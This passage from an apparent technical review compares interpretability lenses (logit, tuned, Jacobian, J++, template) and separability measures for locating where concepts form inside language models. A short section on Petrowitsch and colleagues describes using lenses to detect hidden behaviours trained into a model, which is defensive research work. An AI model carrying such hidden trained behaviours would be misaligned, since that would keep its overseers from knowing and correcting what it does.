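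The evidence for early encoding comes from linear probes, which recovered the count at the word's last token with more than 80 percent accuracy at most layers. For single tokens in Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy exceeded 90 percent in the first layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, it stayed below 80 percent. The researchers tested the probes on words and tokens held out of training, so the probes had not just memorized a list. But a token's spelling never changes, so its embedding can carry information about the letters before any layer has run. The probe results therefore aren't evidence that the count forms at an early layer.

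Datta and colleagues found the late suppression by applying the logit lens at the end of the prompt in about 100 cases that the model got wrong. They measured the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. The gap widened at the end of the stack, which has 36 layers in Qwen2.5-3B and 28 in LLaMA-3.2-3B. The last layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 percent in Qwen and 7 percent in LLaMA.

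A widening gap doesn't establish "suppression", which suggests that the correct digit was ahead and then lost its lead. The same curve would result if the correct digit had never risen and "1" pulled away in the last layers. The gap also had to be positive at the end because the researchers selected wrong answers. They acknowledge that the gap is a proxy that combines a rise in the wrong answer with a fall in the right one. *Semantic Gravity Wells* provides better evidence that late layers can push a leading candidate down, because its forbidden word rises to a peak and then drops.

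Using probes alongside the lens is still useful. The probes show that information about the count was in the residual stream, at the word's position, all along. A researcher with only the lens might conclude that these models never represent the count, because the correct digit is not the top prediction at any stage the lens reveals.

### The layer where an option letter wins

Multiple-choice questions produce the sharpest changes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal named the layer with the largest improvement in the chosen option's rank the hard decision layer. They used 100 questions from each of four question sets and ranked only the four option letters against one another. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the accuracy of the top-ranked letter changed like this:

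| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Chance is 0.25, so the letters before the change carry almost no information in three of the models. Accuracy does jump, between 56 and 80 percent of the way up the layers. The paper is unclear about how abrupt the jump is, because one caption describes the accuracies as averages over all the layers on either side, and another describes the same numbers as the accuracies of two adjacent layers.

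The layer hardly moved when the researchers changed the number of options to three or five. Fine-tuning two of the models on thousands of questions didn't move it either, with one exception. Llama's layer on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, had been out of line with the rest, and fine-tuning brought it into line. Granite also differed by one layer on SuperGPQA, where low accuracy throughout made the steepest step harder to find.

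Two of the paper's stronger claims don't follow. One is that a model has essentially finished choosing at this layer, so that later layers could be removed with little loss. That holds for Qwen in the table, but Llama and Granite gain another 16 or 17 points after the layer, and even Qwen gains 20 when roman numerals replace the letters. The other claim is that the layer is a property of the architecture. All four models are transformers of broadly similar design, yet the layer lies at a different depth in each, which suggests that its depth depends on what each model learned in training. One light pass of fine-tuning over the data would not necessarily change that.

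An answer letter is also an odd marker of where an answer forms, because its meaning depends on the prompt. "B" may stand for a number in one prompt and an animal in the next. A model could work out which option is right at an earlier layer, perhaps at the position of the option's text, and convert this into a letter at layer 18. The lens at the last position would show the same jump. The jump shows where the letter becomes readable. The model has chosen an option by that layer, but may have done so much earlier.

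Gupta and colleagues' tuned-lens readings suggest that models select even an answer letter in two stages. They gave their models questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, each after four worked examples. Within the first half of the layers, the letters A to D rose to the top of the whole vocabulary. In the second half, the top-ranked letter kept changing until late. On a sentiment task, "positive" ranked first by default almost to the last layer. Ranking the four letters only against one another hides the first stage. That stage concerns the format of the answer, because four examples that all end in a letter are enough to make letters likely, whatever the question is about.

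### Objects in pictures and video

All these readings come from the position where the model is about to write, so they mostly concern the next word. Models that take images or video allow a different test, because words read at an image patch describe the input. A separate network turns each patch into a vector, and these vectors enter the language model the same way token embeddings do.

*CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined video models with about seven billion parameters from the LLaVA and Qwen families. It used clips for which the model answered a question about an action or object correctly, but got it wrong when the key object was masked. At each layer, the study measured the share of the object's patches whose top word named the object or action, and the average probability of that word. Both measures were low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle-to-late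 layers and then levelled off. The rise was much smaller at patches away from the object.

This change is in words that describe the input, but it comes late, and it can't mark the point where the information arrives. In a separate intervention, Zhang and colleagues replaced the object's patches with an uninformative average before the first layer, and accuracy on open questions fell from 100 percent to between 17 and 61 percent, depending on the model. Replacing 500 random patches left accuracy at 85 percent or higher. The patches therefore carried information about the object from the start, but the unembedding could express it as a word only in the later layers.

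In a clip of someone standing up, the readings at one fixed patch position still showed words related to sitting after the person had begun to rise, then changed to words related to standing. The paper's interpretation is that the models describe frames one by one and don't represent the transition itself. That is plausible, but the lens might miss a representation of the transition because no single word would name it at one patch.

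*Encoded but Unused* finds less uniform timing for still images. It tests LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has 32 language-model layers, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28, on about 6,000 photographs. For a yellow car, the method finds the highest-ranked token for "yellow" at each patch of the car and counts how many tokens for other colours rank below it. A simple classifier for each layer then uses this score to predict whether the colour is present. In Qwen, evidence for an object's material was already strong in the early layers, while evidence for colour and for the object itself rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA, evidence for the object grew gradually. The paper concludes that no single layer makes visual information available across models and attributes.

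The early result for material is the only one here that comes close to an early reading of the input's meaning, but it also comes from the most lenient measure. "Wood" only has to outrank "metal" and "glass" at the relevant patches, whereas Zhang and colleagues required the right word to rank first in the whole vocabulary. This choice of measure may explain some of the difference between a late, sharp rise and an early, uneven one. It can't explain all of it, because *Encoded but Unused* finds material early and colour late using the same measure in the same model.

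Like the counting study, *Encoded but Unused* finds that a model's states often contain the evidence for the right answer even when the model answers wrongly. It estimates that this was true of 84 percent of LLaVA's errors (lower bound 77.5 percent) and 70 percent of Qwen's (lower bound 61 percent). In these cases, a correct word was readable at the patches.

### What a single word can't tell

In the readings so far, a token's score counts as evidence of a concept. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Readout Prism* that tokens and concepts match poorly in both directions. The unembedding has a single row for "bug", which covers insects, software faults and hidden microphones. Synonyms and translations have separate rows even though they share a meaning.

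A word's logit can't show which of its senses a state represents. Suppose the row for "bug" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for insects and one for software faults. The logit for "bug" is 6 whether a state has 6 units along the insect direction, 6 along the software direction, or 3 along each. It could therefore stay constant across layers while the model moved from one sense to the other. Comparing "bug" with a related word helps. If the row for "insect" contains only the insect direction, the "bug" logit minus the "insect" logit is 0 for the first state and 6 for the second.

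He and colleagues break rows down this way in real models. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each row from a few shared directions, called features. A token's score is then the sum of one contribution per feature, an offset shared by all rows, and a remainder. In Qwen3.5-2B, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the lens scored "bug" about 20 logits above "insect", and the largest contributions came from features associated with software defects.

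The researchers tested the method more widely on sentences labelled with the intended sense of an ambiguous word. In Qwen3.5-2B, eight features per sense identified the right one with about 90 percent accuracy, compared with 41 percent when the researchers shuffled the training labels and 96 percent for a classifier that used the entire state. The sense was therefore recoverable, even though the word's total score would not have revealed it. The breakdown is approximate. Across six models, when the researchers left out the remainder, between 19 and 28 percent of the score differences they tested had the wrong sign or were off by at least half.

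Separate rows for words with the same meaning cause the opposite error, in which a concept looks absent because its score is on a word that nobody tracked. Gupta and colleagues had this problem with Llama3-8B. They defined the start of the second stage in sentiment questions as the layer where "positive" and "negative" held the top two places. In the middle layers, "neutral" often took one of those places, though it was not a permitted answer, and in multiple-choice questions a lowercase letter sometimes displaced a capital. They report that this made their definition pick out a later layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal list the same weakness among their limitations, since an early layer might favour "b" or "second" where they counted only "B".

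Words from different languages raise the same difficulty for the claim that Llama-2 works partly in English. He and colleagues fitted the Jacobian lens, which estimates its correction from a sample of text, once on English and once on Chinese. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the two versions gave different top tokens for every prompt, although the states were identical. Refitting on more text in the same language changed the top token for at most 10 percent of prompts. In a similar comparison of English and German on Qwen3.5-9B, the top tokens differed for up to 87 percent of prompts, yet at one layer the same feature contributed most to both versions' top tokens for 81 percent. These results don't overturn the measurement by Wendler and colleagues, because the plain lens they used isn't fitted to text, but they do weaken any inference from the language of a decoded word to the language of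 the computation. Wendler and colleagues' own interpretation, that the middle layers hold concepts that merely lie nearer to English, is less affected than the claim that the model thinks in English.

Other concepts have names that take more than one token. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracks only the first token of an answer, which seems harmless there because its main results also hold for the 1,071 prompts whose answer is usually a single token, but the shortcut isn't safe in general. Gupta and colleagues followed every token of factual answers such as "New York City". For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict because the model already has the earlier ones in its input. The layer at which the city appears would therefore vary by up to fifteen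 layers depending on which token was tracked, because of how the tokenizer splits the name.

Many of the most important concepts have no name in the vocabulary. A text can be sarcastic, or a request harmful, without any particular word becoming a likely continuation. Researchers usually handle this by choosing a list of related words and using the best rank among them to represent the concept. The longer the list, the more likely it is that one of its words ranks high in an early layer by chance. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a randomly placed word has about a 2 percent chance of falling in the top 1,000. With fifty such words, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent if their ranks are independent. When a list is used to find the layer where a concept first appears, the result therefore needs to be compared with results from unrelated lists of the same length and similar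 word frequency, read from the same states.

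## Readings corrected for differences between layers

Gupta and colleagues found that the top predictions decoded from Pythia's early layers were very common words with the tuned lens and much rarer ones with the logit lens. Both lenses were applied to the same states, so the difference came entirely from how the states were translated into words. The layer where a concept first appears therefore depends partly on the lens, and running several lenses on one model shows how much.

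Two lenses are designed to correct for content that changes direction between layers. The tuned lens learns its correction from the model's outputs, while the Jacobian lens calculates one from how small changes in a state affect later layers. Their readings often differ on the layer where a word appears, and the reasons help show which early readings to trust.

### Failures of the plain lens

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens in 2023 because the logit lens had failed on several models released after GPT-2. It read back input tokens on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, and it also failed on the GPT-Neo models. To address the GPT-Neo failure, nostalgebraist tried a modified version in 2021 that passes each state through the model's last layer before the unembedding. For a sample passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, even this version produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32. Anyone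 using it to locate concepts in that passage would have placed them all in the last third of the model, even if some had formed earlier.

The researchers also measured the lens's bias. They averaged its probabilities over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's actual output, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. A lens could be wrong on every text and still score zero if its errors cancelled out. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size differed by 0.0068 bits.

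A divergence of 4 to 5 bits means that, averaged over texts, the lens gives a typical output token 16 to 32 times less probability than the model does. If a study counts a word as formed once it reaches a fixed probability, words that the lens gives too little probability everywhere will seem to form late, and words that it gives too much will seem to form early. The bias also undermines the popular description of the model as updating a belief from layer to layer as evidence comes in. An observer can't predict which way a rational belief will move, but words that the lens gave too little probability in the middle layers reliably gained probability by the end.

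### The tuned lens

The tuned lens passes the state through an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector, before the usual last steps:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big).$$

Each layer has its own $A_l$ and $b_l$, while the model and its unembedding stay fixed. The vector $b_l$ corrects for whatever the later layers add to every text. In the three-token example where they always add (−2, +2), setting $b_l$ to (−2, +2) and $A_l$ to the identity gives the right word for both texts. The matrix $A_l$ corrects for changes of direction. In the model that stores France along its third entry, it can add the third entry to the first, as layer 10 does, so the lens shows "France" from layer 1.

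Training chooses the map that minimizes the average divergence from the model's final output:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{final}} \,\|\, \mathrm{tuned}_l(h_l)\big)\big].$$

Each map is trained to match the model's own output distribution rather than the actual next word, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts about language that the model doesn't know. Training starts from the identity, where the tuned lens equals the logit lens, and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The resulting lens predicted text better than the logit lens at all depths and had far less bias. This was expected, because training minimizes nearly the same quantity, so Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the maps respond to anything the model itself uses.

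The transfer penalty, which is how much worse a map predicts when applied at a layer other than the one it was trained for, was small between neighbouring layers. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of the two layers' covariance matrices, which describe how the entries of the state vary together. Maps therefore transferred best between layers whose states varied in similar ways, as one would expect if the maps correct for a gradual drift in coordinates. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with a loss of at most 0.3 bits per byte on one collection of text and no significant loss on another.

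A more demanding test, causal basis extraction, uses an optimizer to search for the direction in a state whose removal changes the lens's output the most. Removing a direction means replacing the state's component along it with that component's average. The optimizer then repeats the search at right angles to the directions already found. The researchers removed the same directions from the model's actual states and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

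The researchers also tested whether the lens's output and the model's output shift in the same way when a hidden state is altered. In a smaller Pythia model, they replaced the state's values along its ten most important directions with values from another text. The shifts agreed more closely in later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These experiments make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies on features irrelevant to the model, but they don't show that a word in the lens's reading has already formed in the model. For example, a direction that encodes "the answer is a colour" would affect both the lens and the model long before the model had computed which colour.

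### Reading ahead of the model

This problem is serious because the training loss rewards a map for matching the final output by any means, including using early clues to predict what later layers will compute. Although a linear map can't carry out a long calculation, it can learn which answers usually go with which kinds of text.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by researchers at Anthropic, gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt is a question whose answer is "red", which the model reaches through the unspoken intermediate step "Mars". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, and "Mars" appears only at lower ranks in some layers. According to the researchers, early states reveal what type of word the answer will be, and the tuned lens then shows the most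 likely word of that type.

If so, layer 38 is where the model represents that a colour is needed, and "red" is a default answer that happens to be correct. A matched question about a blue planet would help to test this. If the lens showed "blue" at the same layer, the state would have to contain information about the particular planet. If it still showed "red", the reading would reflect only the most common answer.

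The same paper reports that in the first third of the model's layers, the matrix $A_l$ was close to the identity. When the researchers removed the constant $b_l$ in those layers, the tuned lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens. They conclude that the tuned lens's early advantage came entirely from the constant and had nothing to do with the text. Such a constant would also explain the frequent words in Gupta and colleagues' early readings.

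This can't be true of every model. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained maps of the same kind for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two largest, the top token after the first layer matched the final output at about 20 percent of positions, while the logit lens showed almost no agreement until the late layers. A map that always gave the same token could match 20 percent only if that token was the model's top prediction at a fifth of all positions. In Pythia, the ten most common tokens together accounted for only a third, so these maps must respond to the state.

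Lombardo and colleagues infer that predictive information is present from the earliest layers, in the sense that a trained map can extract it even though the unembedding can't decode it. But much of it may come from the current token alone, as when "Barack" predicts "Obama".

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces training on outputs with a measurement of cause and effect. If each entry of a state changes by a tiny amount, the entries of the final state change too, both at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. The lens uses its average over many texts and positions:

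$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,\mathrm{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the position of the state and $t'$ the position where its effect shows up. If attention between positions is left out, the derivative for a single text is a product with one factor per remaining layer:

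$$\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final}}}{\partial h_l} = \left(I + \frac{\partial F_{L-1}}{\partial h_{L-1}}\right)\cdots\left(I + \frac{\partial F_l}{\partial h_l}\right).$$

If the later layers did not respond to the state, every factor would be the identity $I$, and the Jacobian lens would be the logit lens.

Averaging over texts should keep this lens from showing the answer a state leads to instead of the concept it represents. A state that represents a spider raises the probability of "eight" in a question about legs and of "web" in a question about homes. Over a large and varied sample, these specific effects mostly average out, leaving the state's general tendency to make the model output "spider". The lens can therefore show an intermediate step that the model never outputs.

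The Anthropic researchers averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, though they found that ten were enough to beat the other two lenses at recovering known intermediates. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

The reference implementation differs slightly from the published formula. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that it sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and leaves out the first 16 positions of each text, where states are unusual. The final normalization cancels any overall change of scale, but summing also gives more weight to early positions, because more positions follow them. Two studies that both report a "Jacobian lens" may therefore have used somewhat different matrices.

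Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens can't correct for a constant that the later layers add to every text, because the derivative of a constant is zero. When those layers always add (−2, +2), $J_l$ is the identity, and the lens wrongly gives "cat" for both texts, as the logit lens does.

Averaging can also cancel an effect that is strong in every text. In the earlier example of two entries that are each +1 or −1, suppose a later layer writes their product along the direction for "France". The derivative with respect to one entry equals the value of the other, which is +1 in half the texts and −1 in the rest, so the average is zero. The lens shows nothing about France until the model has written the product, even though the two entries together already determine it. The lens therefore shows when the concept becomes available in a simple form, which in this case is later than when the model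 first holds the information.

### Swapping a word inside the model

Each vocabulary token has a direction at each layer, given by its row of $W_U J_l$. Changing a state along these directions tests whether the model uses what the lens displays. To exchange a concept $s$ for another concept $t$, the researchers put their two directions side by side in a matrix $V$, calculate how much of each the state contains, and swap the two amounts:

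$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\mathrm{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

$V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, recovers the two amounts even when the directions aren't at right angles, and $\sigma$ swaps them. Everything outside the span of the two directions stays the same.

In one prompt, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap put the appropriate new answer first in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

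*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17 percent. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. This result is better evidence about timing than a reading alone, because it shows that the model used the intermediate before it had the answer.

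The order is even clearer in an arithmetic example. When Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top-ranked result is 21 at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths that mattered to the computation.

Other experiments in the paper show that the lens's readings don't always match what the model uses. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. In another task, the model broke lines at roughly the right width, which requires tracking how many characters it has written, yet no number appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the count directly. A study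 relying on the lens would have wrongly reported that the count never formed during ordinary writing.

The Jacobian lens also found directions with larger effects than those from the logit lens or tuned lens. On multi-step questions, removing them changed the output about twice as much, and swaps along them worked more often on all three Claude models. Its advantage may be small in later layers, where the lenses agree. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) studied Minerva-7B, a 32-layer Italian model, in 25 cases where it repeated a falsehood from the prompt although the right answer was readable inside it. Removing the false word's direction at layers 19 to 29 restored the right answer in 11 of them. The paper attributes this success to directions from either the Jacobian lens or the plain unembedding. Removing a random direction or an unrelated word's direction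 did not restore the right answer in any case.

Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe that identified true statements with 77 percent accuracy at layer 10, but removing the probe's direction restored no answers. They take this as proof that a concept can be readable without controlling the output. However, the probe detected truth in general, while the successful intervention removed one false word, so the gap between layers 10 and 19 isn't a difference in timing for a single concept.

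### Refinements and a contrary result

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared lenses for finding hidden behaviours trained into a model. They converted the changes this training made to the model's weights into words. The Jacobian lens usually ranked words related to the behaviour higher within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. Because of this bias, a concept whose word the lens favours in every layer would seem to appear early whether or not it did.

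Petrowitsch and colleagues had more success with the J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which ranked the target word higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11 of 12 settings. They describe a method that sorts a layer's states into eight clusters by similarity, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight matrices using weights that may be negative. It also calculates the derivatives in a way that lets less noise build up. The weights are fitted on practice questions with a known intermediate step, to make that step readable. For example, when a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the fitting favors weights that make "heart" readable.

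Part of the objection to the tuned lens applies here too, since the fitting rewards a readable intermediate at every layer, including layers where the model may not have computed it yet. The risk is smaller because a lens with eight fitted numbers per layer is much less able to learn to guess the intermediate than one with a full matrix. Still, the J++-lens is better for finding what a model represents than where a representation begins.

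Another extension handles words that take several tokens. For about 12,700 common words, the Anthropic researchers collected passages in which the word would come next and averaged the model's states at the end of those passages. They then corrected for the average over all words and for directions that vary a lot regardless of the word, which left one direction per word. This "template lens" could read "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens showed only "black". Like the tuned lens, though, it sometimes gave the answer prematurely, in early layers. Its directions are computed from states that precede a word, so anything that predicts the word can become part of that word's direction.

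In an independent replication on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens generally ranked the model's eventual top token lower than the logit lens did. Over 60 prompts, it did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, with a virtual tie at the remaining layer. The original paper reports the same weakness on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at matching the output through most of the network. The replication doesn't contradict the case for the Jacobian lens, because it didn't test the lens's claimed advantage, which is recovering intermediate concepts that the model doesn't state.

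The replication is still a reason for caution about small models. The Jacobian lens also did worse there when scored on tokens one to five positions ahead, which is closer to what it is supposed to capture. Using five times as many passages to calculate the matrix made no real difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, so the early readings depend too heavily on how the researcher fitted the lens to show where concepts form.

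Much of the logit lens's success came from a preference for common words that has nothing to do with the text. GPT-2's final normalization adds a constant that favours these words, and without it the lens's median rank after the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 in a vocabulary of 50,257. Most of the apparent early prediction at that layer therefore came from the constant. The Jacobian lens's median rank worsened even more, so the order of the two lenses didn't change.

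Even if common and rare words really do differ in depth, a model may still handle them in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task with tokens from four frequency bands, then used an automatic search to find the connections responsible. The search found larger sets of connections for rare tokens, but the sets also worked on one another's tokens. Swapping internal states between the bands gave no reliable evidence that the computations differed.

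### First-appearance layers under different lenses

*Darkness Visible* gives the accuracy of the logit lens and the tuned lens at every layer of GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers numbered 0 to 11. Accuracy is the percentage of tokens for which the top-ranked word is the one that comes next in the text. After layer 0, it was 3.0 percent with the logit lens and 9.0 percent with the tuned lens. After layer 11, it was 39.0 percent with both. The table shows the earliest layer at which each lens reaches a given accuracy.

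| Accuracy threshold | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Difference in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 percent | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 percent | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 30 percent | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 35 percent | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Changing the lens moves the result by up to a third of the model's depth when the threshold is low, but by a single layer when it is high. The fast improvement from layer 7 to layer 9 appears with both lenses, at roughly five to seven percentage points per layer.

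How much the first layer contributes, by contrast, depends on the lens. With the tuned lens, accuracy rises by 5.5 points between the embedding and the state after layer 0, almost as much as at the steepest later step. With the logit lens it rises by only 2.3 points, far less than at several later layers, so the sharp early change is easy to miss. As with the jump in nostalgebraist's readings, this change may only mark the first arrival of information from the rest of the text. The figures average over all kinds of words and don't single out any concept.

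The choice of lens can even change which texts appear to settle in earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues gave questions to the largest Pythia model and recorded the settling layer, after which the top answer stays the same. They compared it with how late in training the model had settled on its answer to the same question, on the theory that harder questions need both more training and more layers. The tuned lens results fitted this theory better on 8 of 11 question sets. On a set about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens, so questions learned late in training tended to settle in later layers under the tuned lens but in earlier ones under the logit lens. The logit lens results fitted better on the remaining three sets, so neither lens can be assumed to give the right order.

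In Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreement between the lenses depended on depth. Up to about layer 33, no two lenses gave similar readings. From about layer 38 to 58, the Jacobian lens began to recover intermediate steps that the logit lens mostly missed. From about layer 62 to 92, the Jacobian and logit lenses converged, while the tuned lens continued to show the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three agreed on the next token. The order of the steps was more robust than their position, so a claim about which of two concepts comes first can hold under a different lens even if the layer assigned to each changes. For example, both the Jacobian lens and the logit lens showed "Mars" before "red", and "nine" before "seven" when the model silently worked out 3² − 2.

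Lombardo and colleagues found an early boundary by studying the trained maps. For each layer, they took the directions that the map's matrix corrects most strongly and measured how similar these were in neighbouring layers. Similarity rose, levelled off and fell again, and they divided the curve into three phases, the first covering about 20 percent of the layers on average. In deeper models, the middle phase was longer, while the other two changed little in length. However, their procedure searches for one boundary in each half of the curve, so it would find an early boundary in almost any curve with a single hump. The boundary also marks a change in the correction the lens needs, which could happen without any concept forming there.

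The useful range of the Jacobian lens raises a similar doubt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* puts it at about layers 38 to 92 of Sonnet 4.5. Before layer 38, the readings were close to noise, and the top word at one position recurred at nearby positions hardly more often than chance. Either the early layers hold little that the model could put into words, or the average derivative fails so far from the output. The paper acknowledges that measurements made with the lens can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

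The researchers therefore ran an experiment without a lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country name, and replaced the name's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They varied the proportions gradually, for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, and measured where each layer's state lay on the line between the states for the two unmixed names. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed near the state for one country, then switched abruptly to near the state for the other.

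This is the best evidence that the change around layer 38 happens in the model and is not just an effect of the lens. At that point, more than a third of the way through its layers, the model settled on one country even when the input was ambiguous. The concept of a country was readable earlier than that, since with unmixed names the countries appeared in the Jacobian lens after only a few layers.

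## Separability curves and the meaning of a peak

The experiment with mixed country names measured the model's states directly, without translating them into words. Separability studies also measure states directly, comparing those for texts that express a concept, such as credibility or sarcasm, with those for texts that don't. Researchers often treat the peak of a separability curve as the layer where the concept is best formed, and take their probe or steering direction from that layer.

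### Three measures of separation

The most common measure of separability is the accuracy of a linear probe, trained separately at each layer and tested on held-out texts. Accuracy is easy to interpret, because guessing gives 50 percent when the two classes are equally large. But it can't rank layers where the probe makes no mistakes, because they all score 100 percent.

The second measure needs no training. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average states of the two classes at layer $l$, the difference-of-means direction is

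$$u_l = \frac{m_A - m_B}{\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert}.$$

The dot product of a state with $u_l$ measures how far the state lies towards class A. Researchers can also compare the directions at two layers, or remove one direction from the model to see what changes.

The third measure, which *The Concept Allocation Zone* uses, divides the distance between the class averages by the spread within the classes:

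$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B\right)}},$$

where $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes at that layer. The trace, tr, adds up the variances of all the entries of the state. Suppose the averages lie 2 apart at one layer and the mean of the two traces is 16. Then S is 2/4, or 0.5. At a later layer the averages lie 6 apart and the mean trace is 36, so S is 6/6, or 1.0. The distance has tripled, but S has only doubled because the states have also spread out.

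Even this doubling doesn't guarantee that the classes have become easier to separate. The trace counts variation in every direction, whereas a classifier's accuracy is limited mainly by variation along the line between the averages. Suppose 1 of the 16 units of variance lies along that line at the first layer, and 9 of the 36 at the second. The standard deviation along the line is then 1 and 3 respectively, so the averages are two standard deviations apart at both layers. If the variation is bell-shaped and independent between directions, the best linear classifier scores 84 percent at each layer, although S has doubled.

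A low S can also be misleading. In a state with 1,600 entries that vary equally and independently, an S of only 0.1 means the class averages are four standard deviations apart, and a linear classifier could reach 98 percent accuracy. If all the variation lay along the line between the averages, a linear classifier could reach only 52 percent at the same S. *The Concept Allocation Zone* acknowledges that S need not rise and fall with linear separability, partly because a few high-variance coordinates can dominate the trace. This undercuts its description of early layers, where it takes an S near zero to mean that the classes are not yet linearly distinguishable.

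### Several peaks for one concept

*The Concept Allocation Zone* is a single-author preprint by James Henry. Its second version, from August 2026, retracts several claims made in the first. It plots S for seven concepts in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts are credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Each concept has 250 pairs of texts written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the states come from the last token of each text.

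The method finds the peaks of each curve and divides the stack of layers at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. The resulting segments are called concept allocation zones. Every layer belongs to a zone, so being in one is not evidence that the concept forms at that layer. In the largest version of GPT-2, the only zone for causation covers all 48 layers.

The curves often have more than one peak, with an average of 2.2 zones per concept in each model. In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12, and in the 32-layer OPT-2.7B, causation peaks at layers 1, 4 and 23. The number of zones depends on how far a peak has to stand out to be counted. For the seven concepts in the largest version of GPT-2, a threshold of 10 percent of the curve's maximum gives seven zones, and 0.5 percent gives ten.

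Some peaks lie in the first two layers, mostly for concepts that particular words tend to signal. Credibility is the clearest example, since a text can signal it with words like "reliable" or "dubious". Word choice is a plausible explanation for these early peaks, but the paper's test found no support for it. If early peaks reflected particular words, the difference-of-means direction there should have been more similar to those words' embeddings than the direction at deep peaks was. The cosine similarity was about 0.02 at both, roughly what random directions would give. This result doesn't rule out word choice, because the states come from the last token. Information about an earlier word must reach that token through attention, which can write it in a different direction from the word's embedding.

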